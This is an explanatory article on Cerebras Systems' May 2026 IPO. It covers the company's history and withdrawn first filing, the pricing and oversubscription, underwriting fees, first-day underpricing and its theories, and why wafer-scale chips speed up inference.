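# The Cerebras IPO of May 2026

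## Cerebras and its two attempts to list

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs artificial intelligence chips about the size of a dinner plate. On 13 May 2026 it priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $185 a share and sold 30 million shares for $5.55 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol CBRS. Nolan and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that early buyers there paid more than twice the offer price. The shares ended the day at $311.07, 68% above the offer price. The IPO's buyers paid for and received their shares on 15 May. By then the banks that ran the sale had used an option to buy another 4.5 million shares, and Cerebras (2026) put the final total at about $6.38 billion before fees.

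On 11 November, the shares stood about 45% below the $185 offer price and 74% below their first-day record, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). They finished the month at roughly $100. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), they jumped about 26% during the day on 1 December after Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, but they were still about a third below the offer price.

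### Computers and computing time

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal settings until its answers improve. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Most of the industry uses graphics processing units (GPUs) for both. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips also suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, large buildings with the power, cooling and network cables that the computers need.

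Cerebras makes each of its chips, which compete with GPUs, from a whole silicon wafer, a thin disc that other chipmakers cut into dozens of chips. The version in production at the IPO, the WSE-3, comes inside a computer, the CS-3, that powers and cools it. According to the company's prospectus, the legal document that describes its business, share offer and risks, customers have two main options: they can buy the computers and install them on their own premises, or rent time on computers that Cerebras runs in its cloud. Some renters reserve a fixed amount of capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it. Others pay per token, a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. In 2025, hardware brought in $358.4 million, and cloud and other services brought in $151.6 million.

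The five founders, Andrew Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker, had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that the chip company AMD bought in 2012 for $334 million. They started on Cerebras in 2015 and incorporated it in April 2016, so both years are given as its founding date. Three venture capital firms, Benchmark, Eclipse and Foundation Capital, led a first investment of $27 million that May. The company spent much of its early money working out how to mount, power and cool such a large chip without cracking or burning it. This work, known as packaging, took about $200 million, at some $8 million a month, before the company had a working product in July 2019.

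Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but found only a few customers, in supercomputing and the life sciences. The founders concede in the letter that opens the prospectus that "our solutions struggled to find a home". By late 2021 investors had put in about $720 million and valued the company at more than $4 billion, but its revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million.

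Demand for AI computing rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Cerebras reported revenue of $78.7 million for 2023, $290.3 million for 2024 and $510.0 million for 2025. The 2025 figure was about 21 times the 2022 figure. The founders attribute the change to speed, writing that once people used AI for real work, everyone saw that fast answers were worth more than slow ones.

That account fits the contracts Cerebras signed from late 2025 onwards better than it fits the company's earlier revenue. Revenue grew by $219.7 million in 2025. Two-thirds of the increase came from hardware, and the company attributes the hardware growth mainly to one customer, a university in Abu Dhabi. Cloud revenue grew by $73.3 million, but that line includes support for machines customers had already bought, and the company dates the growing demand for cloud inference to the second half of the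 year. The AI boom after ChatGPT did increase Cerebras's sales, at first through a very small number of buyers who wanted whole supercomputers.

### How a US IPO works

A company may not sell shares to the American public until it has registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The registration statement, Form S-1, consists mostly of the prospectus. Companies can first send the SEC drafts in private, and its staff reply with questions and requests for changes. The SEC checks whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know. It does not judge whether the shares are a good buy, as a notice on the cover of the prospectus states. The third such draft from Cerebras (2024), dated 29 August 2024, already described the business at length but had blanks for the number of shares, the price range and the exchange.

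The investment banks that run the sale are called underwriters. They buy the new shares from the company at a small discount and resell them to investors at the offer price. Fourteen banks underwrote the Cerebras sale, led by Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS. They paid the company $180.65 for each $185 share and kept the difference, about 2.35% of the offer price.

Before selling the shares, the company goes on a roadshow, a week or two in which its executives present the business to fund managers. US law requires the company to make its registration statement public at least 15 days before the roadshow starts. The company names a price range, the fund managers tell the underwriters how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the underwriters collect these orders in a list called the book.

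At the end of the roadshow the SEC declares the registration effective, which makes the sale lawful, and the company and its underwriters settle on one offer price. For Cerebras both steps fell on 13 May 2026. (Its closing announcement gives the year of effectiveness as 2025, a misprint.)

Trading on the exchange usually starts the next day. Investors then buy shares from one another, so the company receives nothing from those trades. The company gets its money at the closing, when the underwriters pay for the new shares and deliver them to the investors who ordered them. The underwriters also have an over-allotment option, which lets them buy extra shares at the offer price for 30 days. Cerebras's underwriters had used the full option by the closing. Including those extra shares, Cerebras expected to receive about $6.22 billion after fees and expenses. It planned to use about $416 million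 for taxes on employees' stock awards and the rest for general purposes, including running costs and equipment.

### The first filing and its withdrawal

Cerebras (2024) announced its first public registration statement on 30 September 2024, without giving a number of shares or a price range. The offering never reached a roadshow. Srivastava (2025) reported in *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw US IPO* that it was delayed by a US national-security review of a $335 million investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The investment was cleared in March 2025, but the filing still did not progress.

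On 30 September 2025, exactly a year after its first filing, Cerebras said it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion. On 3 October, it asked the SEC to withdraw the registration. The SEC had never declared the registration effective, and Cerebras had sold no shares under it.

Cerebras gave no reason in its withdrawal request, saying only that it did not intend to go ahead with the offering "at this time", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). Two days later Feldman, the chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that not explaining the withdrawal had been a mistake, according to Newsio's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, says it still intends to go public* (2025). Feldman wrote that the business had improved and that the company wanted to file again with current figures. In a statement,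 the company called the old document "stale" and described its withdrawal as an administrative step that would not affect the timing of the IPO. Outsiders could not check the claim about timing, because Cerebras had never published a date. The company listed seven months after the withdrawal.

The filing was out of date. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), from a firm that tracks new listings, noted that Cerebras had not updated it since September 2024. The filing's figures ended in June 2024, with revenue of $206 million over the previous twelve months. The quarterly figures in the later prospectus add up to about double that, $420 million, for the twelve months to September 2025. The business was also moving from selling systems towards a cloud service, as Newsio (2025) reported, although hardware's share of revenue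 fell only from 73% in 2024 to 70% in 2025.

But a company can update an old registration by filing an amendment, so the need for new figures doesn't explain why Cerebras withdrew the filing altogether. The private funding seems the likelier reason. With another $1.1 billion, the company could wait to list, and SiliconANGLE wrote that the funding and the withdrawal were probably connected, though Feldman had said after the funding round that Cerebras still planned to list. The timing was also poor for a quick revision, because a government shutdown that began the same week had left the SEC with a small staff.

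### Two private rounds and a second filing

Private companies raise money by selling new shares to investors in rounds, which they label by letter. After a small round in 2024, the price per share more than doubled in each of Cerebras's next three share sales, including the IPO. The share numbers for the private rounds are the money raised divided by the price per share.

| Sale | Date | Price per share | Money raised | Shares sold |
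|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F-1 | July–September 2024 | $14.66 | $85 million | about 6 million |
| Series G | September 2025 | $36.23 | $1.1 billion | about 30 million |
| Series H | Early 2026 | $89.01 | $1.0 billion | about 11 million |
| IPO | May 2026 | $185.00 | $5.55 billion | 30 million |

Cerebras sold about as many shares in its IPO as in its Series G round less than eight months earlier, but raised five times as much money. The largest change in its business between the two was a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, signed in December 2025 and announced the following month. Early backers gained even more. According to Bloomberg's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026), Benchmark had invested $268 million, and its stake was worth about $3.2 billion at the offer price.

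The company also had more use for the money than in 2024. A firm that sells computers is paid around delivery or earlier, while one that rents out computing time has to pay for the machines first and earn the cost back over years. In 2024 Cerebras's customer deposits rose by $640.3 million, and its operations generated $452.0 million in cash. In 2025 deposits fell by $285.9 million as it delivered machines that customers had already paid for, and operations used $10.0 million. Spending on property and equipment, mostly systems for its own cloud, rose from $23.4 million to $382.7 million. The OpenAI contract committed Cerebras to far more of this spending. OpenAI lent it about $1.0 billion towards the work in January 2026, and the Series H money came in the same month.

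Cerebras submitted its new registration confidentially early in 2026 and made it public on Friday 17 April. That day, Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that the deal would raise $2 billion. On 4 May the company offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, which would raise up to $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026). It raised the price range on 11 May and on 13 May priced the shares at $185, above the new range. By then the offer had grown to 30 million shares. The second attempt took 27 days from public filing to first trade, while the first had lasted a year and three days without reaching a price range.

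## The offer price and the demand for shares

Cerebras and its underwriters set the $185 offer price through bookbuilding, the usual method for US IPOs, in which investors' orders during the roadshow guide the price. If orders come in fast, the company can raise its published price range or offer more shares (upsizing). If they come in slowly, it can cut the price or postpone the sale. Fund managers can change or cancel their orders until the roadshow ends. After the pricing, the underwriters decide how many shares each investor gets.

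### From $115 to $185 in nine days

In March the offering looked likely to raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). By 1 May, before the roadshow began, Cerebras wanted as much as $4 billion, and investors had already indicated more than $10 billion in potential orders to its banks, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Target Up to $4 Billion* (2026). These were early expressions of interest, because the company had not yet published a price.

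Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) gave the first terms on 4 May, and Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) raised the range a week later. The last column of the table adds the shares the underwriters could buy under their over-allotment option.

| Date | Shares offered | Price per share | Money raised | With the full option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115–125 | $3.22–3.50 billion | $3.70–4.03 billion |
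| 11 May | 30 million | $150–160 | $4.50–4.80 billion | $5.18–5.52 billion |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion | $6.38 billion |

The final terms raised $2.05 billion more than the top of the first range would have, mostly because of the higher price. Selling the original 28 million shares for $60 more each accounts for $1.68 billion of that, and the two million added shares account for the other $370 million. Reports of the proceeds under the 11 May terms differ slightly because most outlets used the top of the range, which gives $4.8 billion, while Renaissance Capital's figure of $4.7 billion matches the midpoint.

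The planned price range rose quickly between the two filings. On Friday 8 May, the company expected to raise it to $125–135, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026). By Sunday, the range under consideration was $150–160, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters in *Cerebras to raise IPO price range to $150-$160 as demand surges*. On 12 May, one day after that range became official, Cerebras was telling investors to expect a price above it, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026).

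Cerebras says in its prospectus that it negotiated the final price with the lead underwriters. It lists factors they considered, including the company's prospects, recent sales and earnings, the prospects of its industry, and the share prices and valuation ratios of similar companies. These factors probably did not change enough in nine days to explain a price 54% above the middle of the first range, so investors' orders for shares are the more likely reason.

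### Orders for "more than 20 times" the shares

An offering is oversubscribed when investors order more shares than the company is selling. Oversubscription is usually measured by dividing the number of shares ordered by the number on offer, and the reported figure for Cerebras is "more than 20 times". The earliest known report of that figure is the Bloomberg article of 8 May, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Cerebras gave no figure for orders when it announced the closing of the sale.

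On 8 May the company was still offering 28 million shares at $115–125. Orders for twenty times that number would total 560 million shares, worth between $64 billion and $70 billion. On 13 May, Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) gave the same multiple, and Quartz (2026) repeated it. If the multiple applied to the final terms of 30 million shares at $185, investors had ordered 600 million shares for $111 billion. But Reuters presented the demand as the cause of the higher price and share count, which suggests that the multiple describes orders at the earlier, lower price.

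The order book for an IPO shrinks as the offer price rises. Suppose a company has 30 million shares to sell. Investors order 40 million shares at up to $130, another 25 million at up to $160 and another 35 million at up to $200. At $125 the book holds orders for 100 million shares, more than three times the offer. At $150 it holds orders for 60 million, or twice the offer. At $185 it holds orders for only 35 million, slightly more than the offer.

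Morgan Stanley, the lead bank, asked institutions to state the number of Cerebras shares they wanted and the highest price they would pay, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026). These limit orders let the underwriters add up the demand at each price. Investors can otherwise order shares at whatever the final price turns out to be, and the bank learns much less from those orders. One of Bloomberg's sources said the purpose was to gauge the "true level of demand" at different valuations.

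Even investors who set a price limit can exaggerate how many shares they want, and in a popular IPO they have good reason to. They pay only for the shares they receive, and they expect to receive a fraction of what they order. For example, if ten funds each want 6 million shares of a 30-million-share offering, real demand is 60 million shares, twice the offering. If every fund expects to get half its order, each orders 12 million, and the offering looks four times oversubscribed. When the funds hear that, they expect to get only a quarter of what they order, so each raises its order to 24 million. Orders now total eight times the offering, although each fund still wants only 6 million shares.

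A fund that pads its order risks getting far more shares than it wanted if other investors drop out, just as the offering is turning out to be unpopular. Underwriters, who deal with the same funds repeatedly, can also give less weight to an order that looks too large for the buyer. These checks are weakest when everyone expects the shares to be scarce and the price to jump, because a fund that receives too many can then sell the surplus at a profit. By the second week of May, investors had good reason to expect both scarcity and a price jump in the Cerebras offering.

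The size of the reported order book also suggests that investors ordered more shares than they wanted. They had ordered roughly 2.6 times the total number of shares Cerebras would have outstanding after the offering, which was about 215 million. In a week, they had also gone from about $10 billion in potential orders to more than $64 billion. Formal marketing began that week and would have brought in new buyers, but it is hard to believe that investors wanted to hold six times as much. Neither comparison shows how much investors inflated their orders.

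The offer price is better evidence of demand than the multiple. Cerebras sold all 30 million shares at $185, so investors wanted at least that many at that price, and the first-day jump in the share price suggests they wanted many more.

At Cerebras's request, the underwriters set aside up to 1.5 million of the 30 million shares, or 5%, for long-serving employees and people whom management chose. These people could include business contacts and the friends and family of managers and employees. If fully used, the reserve would be worth $277.5 million at the offer price and leave 28.5 million shares for other investors.

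### The over-allotment option and the two totals

Some accounts say Cerebras raised $5.55 billion, and others say $6.38 billion. The larger figure includes the 4.5 million shares that the underwriters bought under the over-allotment option, or greenshoe.

The option lets the underwriters sell more shares to investors than they have committed to buy from the company. They then owe shares they do not yet have, which traders call a short position. If the market price falls below the offer price, they can buy the missing shares on the exchange, which supports the price, and the company issues no extra shares. If the price rises, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use the option to buy the shares from the company at the offer price less their discount.

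At the first day's closing price, 4.5 million Cerebras shares would have cost the underwriters about $1.40 billion on the exchange, compared with $813 million under the option. They had used the whole option by the time the offering closed, which brought the total to 34.5 million shares. Underwriters may also sell more shares than the option covers, but they must then buy the excess on the exchange. According to the prospectus, they are more likely to sell these extra shares when they fear that the price will fall.

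### Fees and net proceeds

The $5.55 billion and the $6.38 billion are both gross proceeds, the amount investors paid. Cerebras received less, after the underwriters' discount of $4.3475 a share and its own costs, such as legal and accounting bills.

| | 30 million shares | 34.5 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gross proceeds | $5,550.0 million | $6,382.5 million |
| Underwriters' discount | $130.4 million | $150.0 million |
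| Other expenses (estimate) | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Net proceeds | $5,408.5 million | $6,221.4 million |

The 2.35% discount was lower than the 7% that underwriters usually take on smaller US offerings. At 7%, Cerebras would have paid $388.5 million on the first 30 million shares, about three times what it did pay. Large issuers can generally get better terms because banks compete for the biggest deals and because the costs of a prospectus and a roadshow do not rise in proportion to the size of the offering.

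Of the fourteen banks named as underwriters, Morgan Stanley took about 9.8 million of the 30 million shares, and Citigroup and Barclays took about 5.9 million each. Credit Agricole and First Citizens took none. Credit Agricole instead served as Cerebras's financial adviser on the offering, for a separate fee of up to 1.67% of the discount, or about $2.2 million before the option. The underwriters could also pass on up to $2.61 of the $4.35 per-share discount to other dealers who sold shares.

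Cerebras had also given some of the banks the right to take a leading part in any further share sale it made up to September 2026, a benefit that does not appear in the table. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, treats that right as additional pay worth 1% of the offering's proceeds, although Cerebras paid no cash for it. Including it brings the banks' compensation to about 3.35%, still less than half of the usual 7%.

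### What Cerebras planned to do with the money

The prospectus specifies an amount for only one use of the proceeds, $416.1 million for taxes on employees' restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee shares once certain conditions are met. At Cerebras, the employee had to work for a set time, and the company had to go public or go through a similar event. The IPO met the second condition, so about 4.8 million units held by employees who had already worked long enough turned into shares at once.

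US tax law treats such shares as pay, so the employer has to withhold tax on their value. At $185 each, the 4.8 million shares were worth about $888 million. Cerebras planned to keep about 2.2 million of them and pay the tax in cash from the IPO, a method called net settlement. This kept those shares off the market, because employees did not need to sell them to cover the tax. The cost to Cerebras rose with the offer price. At $120, the middle of the first price range, the tax on the same awards would have required about $270 million in cash.

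Cerebras said the rest of the money was for general purposes and did not break it down further. It said it might buy or license other businesses or technology, but had no commitments to do so. It also warned investors that management would have broad discretion over the money. Cerebras had just promised to build a great deal of computing capacity, and this discretion meant it could spend most of the money on equipment and data centers.

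Cerebras had spent little of the IPO money by the end of June. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, including restricted cash, about $7.3 billion more than at the start of the year. It raised about $7.9 billion from financing over the same six months, after the tax payments. Most of that came from the IPO, with smaller sums from the Series H round and the OpenAI loan. Spending on property and equipment tripled from a year earlier to $548.9 million, some of it before the offering. The company also had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, so it had yet to pay for much of its expansion.

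## The first-day rise and what it cost the company

Cerebras shares opened on Nasdaq at $350 on 14 May 2026, 89% above the offer price, Shetti, Wang and Cherney reported for Reuters. The shares peaked at $386.34, according to the technology news site Converge Digest (2026), and were down to $328 by mid-afternoon, Capital Brief reported in *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing*. They closed at $311.07, for a first-day return (the change from the offer price to the first closing price) of 68%.

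Nasdaq opens a new listing with an auction, which collects orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands. For Cerebras that price was $350. The shares then rose to $385 before a trading halt, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*. Some reports gave a higher opening price than $350, probably because reporters mistook this early peak for the first trade. The financial news site investingLive reported that trading started at $385, and Nolan and Goldman put the shares more than 100% above the offer price "when trading opened".

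The 68% gain went only to investors who received shares at $185. Anyone who bought at the opening price and held to the close lost money. The last column of the table uses the closing price on Friday 15 May, after the shares had fallen another 10%.

| Bought at | Price paid | Return by Thursday's close | Return by Friday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $185.00 | +68% | +51% |
| Opening trade | $350.00 | −11% | −20% |
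| Thursday's high | $386.34 | −19% | −28% |

An investor who bought $10,000 of shares in the offering had shares worth about $16,800 at the end of the first day, while one who invested the same amount when trading opened had shares worth about $8,900.

### Who could buy at $185

Most shares in a US offering go to institutions such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. The Swiss bank Julius Baer writes that first-day gains go almost exclusively to investors who receive shares at the offer price, typically institutions. Wealth Professional's *IPOs* says ordinary investors are normally left out altogether, because large and well-connected funds are better placed to get shares that everyone expects to rise.

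Some individuals may have received Cerebras shares through a broker, because under the prospectus the lead banks could set aside shares for customers of the underwriters' online brokerages. Cerebras did not say how many. The underwriters also told the company that they did not intend to sell more than 5% of the offering to discretionary accounts, in which a broker chooses investments for a client. Underwriters do not normally publish who received shares, so outsiders cannot tell how the banks divided this offering between funds and individuals.

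A directed share program reserved up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and people chosen by management. If they bought the whole reserve, they had a combined paper gain of $189 million by the close of the first day of trading. Most of them could sell immediately, because shares bought through the program carried no lock-up unless the buyer was already bound by one. In effect, Cerebras's managers could give friends, relatives and business contacts a discount at the expense of the company's existing shareholders.

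### Money left on the table

The usual measure of what a first-day rise costs is "money left on the table": the first closing price minus the offer price, multiplied by the number of shares sold. For Cerebras:

($311.07 − $185.00) × 30 million = $3.78 billion

Cerebras left $3.78 billion on the table, or $4.35 billion including the 4.5 million over-allotment shares. The lower figure is comparable with those compiled by Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who has tracked US IPOs for decades and excludes over-allotment shares. His list, *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm* (Ritter, 2025), runs to June 2025. Cerebras would rank third on it, behind Visa in 2008 ($5.08 billion) and Airbnb in 2020 ($3.94 billion) and just ahead of Snowflake in 2020 ($3.75 billion). The list does not adjust for inflation and omits foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, such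 as Alibaba, which left $8.29 billion.

The $3.78 billion was about 29 times the underwriters' discount on the same 30 million shares and more than seven times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. It does not appear in the accounts as a cost because no cash left the company. Existing shareholders bore it through dilution, owning a smaller part of the company than they would have at a higher offer price. At $311.07 a share, Cerebras could have raised its $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares instead of 30 million. The $3.78 billion comes to about $20 for each of the roughly 185 million shares that existed before the offering.

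This calculation assumes that Cerebras could have sold all 30 million shares at $311.07, which is doubtful. The closing price shows what some buyers would pay for the shares on sale at the end of the day, but the underwriters would have needed buyers for the whole offering. Many of the funds that received shares at $185 may not have wanted them at $311, and investors who ordered mainly because they expected a quick profit would have dropped out. Some of the first day's buying was also a response to the jump and the publicity around it, neither of which would have happened at a much higher offer price.

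A smaller increase in the offer price was more realistic. Each extra $10 would have brought in $300 million before fees, so a price of $220 would have raised another $1.05 billion. Nobody outside the banks knows how many orders would have remained at that price.

### The small supply of tradable shares

The small number of shares available to trade also affected the closing price. The 34.5 million shares in the offering could be traded on the first day. Employees below executive rank could sell up to 2.5 million more, for a total of at most 37 million, or about 17% of the shares outstanding. Lock-up agreements and similar restrictions covered nearly all the rest.

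Suppose outside investors would buy 37 million shares at $311, or 100 million at $200. If only 37 million are for sale, the price settles at $311. If existing holders could offer another 63 million, it would have to fall to $200, even with no change in the company. Investors who think a share is overpriced can normally push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. But there are few shares to borrow just after an IPO. Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that the most optimistic investors set the price in such conditions, because pessimists can't act on their view.

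Cerebras let employees sell up to another 2.5 million shares early, on the second day of trading, because the first close was above $246.05, or 133% of the offer price. The schedule in the prospectus does not support the figure of around 30 million shares that Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) gave for that day's release. About 27.7 million of those shares belonged to directors, officers and outside investors, who had to wait until after the company's first-quarter results.

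A small supply of shares makes the price more sensitive to demand, and demand for Cerebras was very strong. A small supply does not push up the price by itself. Most US companies sell only a minority of their shares in an IPO and restrict sales of the rest, yet half of IPOs rise by 7% or less on the first day.

### How unusual was 68%?

*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports an average first-day return of 19.0% for 9,343 US offerings from 1980 to 2025, and 31.2% for those of technology companies. In 2025 the averages were 29.3% for all offerings and 33.4% for technology offerings, so Cerebras rose about twice as much as the average technology offering of the year before.

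Cerebras's size makes its first-day rise more unusual. In Ritter's data since 2001, companies with annual sales of $100 million to $500 million, in 2024 dollars, rose 22.2% on average on their first day, and companies with higher sales rose 13.3%. Cerebras had revenue of $510 million, close to the line between the two groups.

Rises like this were ordinary during the dot-com boom. The average first-day rise was 71.2% in 1999 and 56.3% in 2000, and technology companies averaged 86.7% and 69.2%. In the first quarter of 2000, 48 companies doubled in price on their first day. Cerebras was briefly up by more than 100% but closed below that. In all of 2025, five companies closed up more than 100% on their first day, including the stablecoin issuer Circle and the design software maker Figma.

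### Why companies sell too cheaply

Finance researchers call the gap between the offer price and the first closing price underpricing. One of the best-known explanations for it comes from Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986), which assumes that some investors know which offerings are good and order only those, while others cannot tell and order everything. The uninformed investors then get all the shares they order in bad offerings but only a few in good ones, where they compete with the informed. This is called a winner's curse because a fully filled order suggests that the offering is bad.

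For example, suppose one offering will rise 20% and another will fall 10%. An uninformed investor orders $1,000 of each, but receives only $250 of the first and the full $1,000 of the second. The investor gains $50 on the first and loses $100 on the second, even though the two offerings rose by 5% on average. To keep uninformed investors buying, companies have to set their prices low enough that these investors break even across all offerings.

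The data support Rock's premise, since 16.5% of the IPOs in Ritter's sample fell on their first day. But the theory explains a moderate average discount better than it explains a 68% rise in a popular offering. Even uninformed investors knew from press reports of "more than 20 times" oversubscription that others wanted the shares. Cerebras was in no danger of losing these investors, and it could have sold the whole offering without them.

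*How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989), by Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt, explains the discount in the offer price as payment to investors for information. During the roadshow, underwriters try to learn what large investors think the shares are worth. Strong interest helps raise the price that everyone pays, so investors have a reason to understate their interest. To get honest answers, underwriters give more shares to investors who report good news and set the price below what that news would justify.

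If that is right, the offer price should rise when demand is strong, but not by enough to prevent a first-day rise. Kathleen Weiss Hanley found this pattern in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993). Companies that priced above their published range had the largest first-day rises. Ritter's figures, which use the first range a company publishes, show that the pattern has lasted.

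| Average first-day return | Priced below range | Within range | Above range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2025 | 3% | 12% | 50% |
| 1999–2000 | 8% | 26% | 122% |
| 2020–2025 | 6% | 21% | 51% |

Cerebras and its banks raised the offer price by $65, from the $120 midpoint of the first range to $185. The shares closed their first day $126 above that, so the offer price captured about a third of the total increase. An investor who knew only that Cerebras had priced above its range could have expected a first-day rise of around 50%.

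It is less clear that Cerebras was paying for information. Underwriters don't need to reward investors for public information, and by 12 May the press had reported both the size of the order book and the plan to price above the new range. But the limit orders that Morgan Stanley requested showed the highest price each fund would pay, which the press did not have. If many funds named limits far above $185, the discount was a very expensive reward for their honesty. If few did, the banks had less reason to think that a much higher price would work. Neither the limits nor the allotments are public, so it is impossible to check whether the most helpful investors got the most shares.

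Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter asked why companies accept underpriced IPOs in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002). Part of their answer is that underwriters can benefit from a low price. Underwriters earn a percentage of the proceeds, which gives them some reason to want a high price, but the funds that receive cheap shares are also their clients and can give them trading commissions and other business in return.

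The fee gave Cerebras's banks little reason to hold out for a higher price. An extra $10 a share would have cost the investors $300 million and earned the underwriters about $7 million between them. A bank would therefore earn more from a lower price if its clients gave it more than 2.35 cents in extra business for each dollar they gained. Even Credit Agricole, the separate financial adviser, would have earned at most about $118,000 from the extra $10. US brokerage rules forbid banks to hand out IPO shares in exchange for excessive commissions, and there is no evidence that Cerebras's underwriters did so. The underwriters also raised the price so far that the investors who bought the 30 million shares paid $1.95 billion more than they would have at $120.

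Loughran and Ritter also argue that owners do not complain about the money left on the table because they weigh it against the gain in their own wealth. A company leaves the most when demand turns out far stronger than expected, which is also when its owners discover that they are much richer than they thought. At $120 a share, Cerebras's existing shareholders could expect their 185 million shares to be worth about $22 billion. At the first close the shares were worth about $58 billion, a gain more than nine times the money left on the table. Benchmark's stake was worth $5.5 billion at the close, according to Axios. That was about $2.3 billion more than at the offer price, while its part of the money left on the table was roughly $350 million.

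Hanley's pattern and Loughran and Ritter's account of incentives explain the Cerebras price best. The banks and the company raised the price substantially as orders came in, but then neither had a strong reason to push for another $20 or $50 a share.

### Arguments for a low price

Banks usually defend a first-day jump by arguing that investors who receive cheap shares will be grateful and loyal, and will hold them for the long term. Tully (2025) described this argument in *Circle IPO leaves $1.76 billion on the table*, a Fortune article published just after Circle rose 167% on its first day. Tully judged that the arrangement usually costs the company an enormous amount, whatever its benefits.

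A big first-day jump seems unlikely to build a stable group of owners. In a companion set of tables, Ritter (2026) compared the number of shares traded on an IPO's busiest early day, almost always the first, with the number sold in the offering. Since 2001, that day's trading volume has been 119% of the shares sold for offerings that rose more than 60%, compared with 52% for those that rose less than 10%. The same share can change hands several times in a day, so this does not prove that most of the original buyers sold, but it does show that big jumps attract heavy short-term trading.

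Eric Vishria, a partner at Benchmark, played down the first day in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*, comparing an IPO to a professional sports draft. "You can have good draft days and bad draft days," Vishria said, and neither determines how a career will go. Benchmark sold no shares in the offering and planned to keep its stake after the lock-up, so the offer price mattered less to it than the price years later, although the discount still increased the dilution of its stake.

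A better defense is that $311 was too high. Shares that jump on their first day have often fallen afterward. Using Renaissance Capital's data, Axios (2025) found in December 2025 that none of that year's ten biggest first-day risers was still above its first close. Figma raised about $3 billion less than it could have in July 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate cited by the law firm Olshan, and its shares had fallen more than 80% by the time Cerebras listed. By November, Cerebras's own shares were far below the $185 offer price, so even investors who bought at that price and held on had lost money.

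That record supports the view that $185 was a full price for the business, and makes $3.78 billion a poor estimate of how far the banks undervalued the company. It is a weaker defense of selling at $185 in May, when some investors were willing to pay much more. Cerebras would have kept any extra money it raised, whatever happened to the shares afterwards.

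## How a wafer-sized chip speeds up inference

Cerebras's main selling point is speed. In its prospectus, the company claims its inference is "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based systems and credits the size of its chip. The WSE-3 covers 462 square centimeters of silicon, compared with about 8 for a large GPU chip. The extra area makes room for a fast kind of memory that GPUs can use only sparingly, and memory usually limits how fast an AI chip generates text.

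### The memory limit

A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer runs the model in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer must finish one before starting the next.

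For every new token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again, and it does little with each one: a multiplication and an addition. A GPU can do this arithmetic much faster than its memory can supply the weights, so during decode most of its circuits sit idle. The speed for one user therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from its memory each second:

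maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the processor has to read 140 gigabytes (GB) for every token. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's B200, the GPU that Cerebras uses for comparison, reads 8,000 GB a second. One pass through the weights therefore takes the B200 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second. The WSE-3 reads 21 million GB a second, so one pass takes 6.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) and the limit is 150,000 tokens a second.

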